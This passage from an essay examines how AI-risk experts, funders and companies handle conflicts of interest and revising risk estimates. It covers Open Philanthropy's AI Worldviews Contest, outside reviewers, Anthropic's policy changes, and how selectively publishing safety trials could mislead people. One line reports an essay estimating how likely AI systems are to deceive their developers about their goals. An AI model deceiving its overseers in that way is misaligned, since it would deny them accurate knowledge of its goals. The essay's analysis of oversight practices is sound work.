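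Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most hazard experts probably believe what they say, so disclosure gives their audience little idea of how far to adjust for the conflict of interest. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which studied advisers with reputations to protect, concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But governments facing a rare hazard may have only a few experts to choose from, which would make competition a weak safeguard.

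Despite these results, disclosing interests is still worthwhile because other researchers need that information to test for bias. But disclosure alone can't be expected to correct an estimate.

### Paying for counter-arguments

A foundation that believes a hazard is real often hears from people who share its view and want its money. It can pay critics to supply arguments its own staff might not look for. This addresses the one-sided search that Kunda described, although the staff still have to judge the critics' arguments.

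Open Philanthropy tried this in 2023 with its AI Worldviews Contest, which offered $225,000 for six essays. Schukraft (2022) explained in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the organization wanted to keep testing its arguments about AI. Entrants could address the probability of AGI by 2043, or the probability that losing control of AGI would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070.

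The judges were Open Philanthropy staff, whose starting estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from about 5% to 50% for a catastrophe. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants could not tailor their essays to one judge's views. Some judges came from its global health team, so their jobs probably depended less on AI being dangerous.

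*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the winners, chosen from 135 entries, were generally more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. One second-prize essay argued that AI systems were less than 1% likely by default to deceive their developers about their goals. An essay that shared first prize used interest rates to argue that investors did not expect AGI within 30 years. If people expected either enormous wealth or extinction, they would have less reason to save, and rates should rise. Commenters replied that investors might not have thought much about AGI.

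Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the foundation considered the best recent challenge to its views. Schukraft disclosed in a footnote that the foundation had recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute after the tournament ended. Readers cannot determine from this disclosure whether the money made the institute more or less willing to criticise its funder.

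A reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that its staff held differing views, and that the entries had not moved the judges' views "a ton". Another reader asked which beliefs had changed and why. Zvi Mowshowitz warned that other people would not know what to do with the results unless they knew which arguments the judges had found useful.

The judges may have been right to move little. They probably knew many of the arguments already, and some winning essays had weaknesses. One estimated the risk by combining the probabilities of several stages, and the forecaster Jaime Sevilla objected that it had wrongly treated those stages as independent. But the foundation published the range of the judges' estimates only before the contest, so outsiders cannot tell who moved or by how much. Publishing each judge's estimates anonymously, from before and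 after the contest, would have taken almost no effort. The later adversarial collaboration published both its before and after estimates.

### Separating assessment from response

In 1976, the CDC's director both advised the government on the danger of swine flu and recommended the vaccination programme. A separate assessor could have lowered the risk estimate without having to admit that its own programme was unnecessary. Separating the two roles should therefore reduce the influence of an organisation's interest in its own survival, and it may also reduce motivated reasoning.

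Regulators have tried something similar in accounting, where they forced firms to separate auditing from consulting (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, *The Limits of Transparency*). Disclosure is still the most common remedy for conflicts of interest. The best experimental support for separation is Murrie's study of forensic experts, whose scores tended to favour whichever side they thought was paying them. The quick revisions by SAGE, which had no permanent budget to defend, are weaker support.

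In AI, a separate assessor may still have a stake in the result. METR relies on donations and has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment protects it from one kind of pressure, but people who worry about AI are the most likely to donate. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department. Its staff have no product to sell, but they might lose funding if ministers decided that AI was not dangerous.

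Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers of its regular risk reports bar reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers from having close personal relationships with anyone who works there. A reviewer also should not depend entirely on AI companies for its revenue and success. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that readers would need to assess the risk. It must also arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, requests one, though that review may be private or partial.

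These rules mainly guard against reviewers who want to please Anthropic. They would not exclude an organisation that would lose its donations if AI turned out to be safe. A panel could include both kinds of reviewer, but their errors might not cancel out. An assessor that covers many hazards may be better, because it can play down one of them, as the US Geological Survey does with Yellowstone, and still have work to do.

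### Making it cheaper to stop

If experts are slow to lower a risk estimate because they have no other work to move to, helping them find some should make lowering it easier. The case histories fit this idea. The Senate's Y2K committee had an end date and closed on time, while the March of Dimes had no end date and took years to change course. But the two differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of an end date.

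When a program to address a hazard has an end date, somebody has to justify continuing it, so nobody has to propose stopping it and take the blame if the danger returns. End dates suit a hazard with a deadline better than one that may grow. Closing an AI safety institute on a fixed date could be reckless if models were still improving, so regularly deciding whether to renew it would be safer.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a partial example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as outsiders did in its reward programme, with a target date of 1 January 2027. It met the goal in October and removed it from the list. The example is only partial because Anthropic removed the goal after completing it, without deciding that a danger was smaller.

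A more recent precaution could provide a better test. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A pause costs an AI company sales, so the company will want to end it. Outsiders could judge the decision to end it more easily if Anthropic stated beforehand which results the decision would depend on.

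A broad mission also makes it easier for an organisation to stop working on a hazard. RAND studies many subjects, so its reassuring trial of language models did not threaten its existence. Open Philanthropy could move money from AI to global health. Small organisations devoted to AI risk cannot switch subjects so easily, but their funders could help by promising a year's support to any team whose own research showed that its problem no longer needed work. This would address the loss of income, but not of standing or purpose.

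### Rules that bind in both directions

Critics could object that these practices would benefit AI companies most. A rule that makes it easier for a worried expert to lower a risk estimate also gives companies a way to press for weaker safeguards. Companies have more money and lawyers than nonprofits, so they may use the rule more effectively.

Anthropic's policy provides some support for this concern. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers in question did not warrant that protection. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for changing what it had promised. The policy then in force also allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI's April 2025 framework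 had a similar provision. Neither provision depended on evidence of lower risk, since a competitor's carelessness does not make a model less dangerous.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that some of its commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, but it did not lower any existing safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Nine months later, the company chose to pause releases anyway.

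Supporters of advance rules can reply that the problem in these cases was too much freedom to change course for reasons other than evidence about risk. A rule could allow weaker safeguards only after specified evidence of lower risk, and require stronger ones after equally strong evidence of higher risk. Under such a rule, a company could not cite its competitors as a reason to weaken safeguards. A safety organisation could not dismiss a good result just because the next model might be different, and would have to say in advance how much that possibility should count.

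Such a rule would also have to cover which evidence people publish. Suppose a trial is reassuring 80% of the time if a model is harmless and 20% of the time if it is dangerous. Suppose also that a company may relax its safeguards once its estimate of the danger falls below 5%. Two reassuring trials would lower a 20% estimate to about 1.5%. But a company that secretly ran ten trials on a dangerous model would have a 62% chance of getting at least two reassuring results, and could publish only those. If the other eight were alarming, anyone who saw all ten should be almost certain that the model was dangerous.

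A safety organisation could mislead people in the same way. If it ran ten trials on a harmless model, it would have a 62% chance of getting at least two alarming results, and publishing only those would raise a 20% estimate to 80%. Requiring both sides to register every trial and publish every result would make selective publication much harder.

Voluntary rules remain weak because whoever writes them can also change them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company publishes every version with a list of changes, so critics can see when it loosened a commitment and what reason it gave. Critics could not track an expert's changes this way if the expert had never written down what would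 change their mind.
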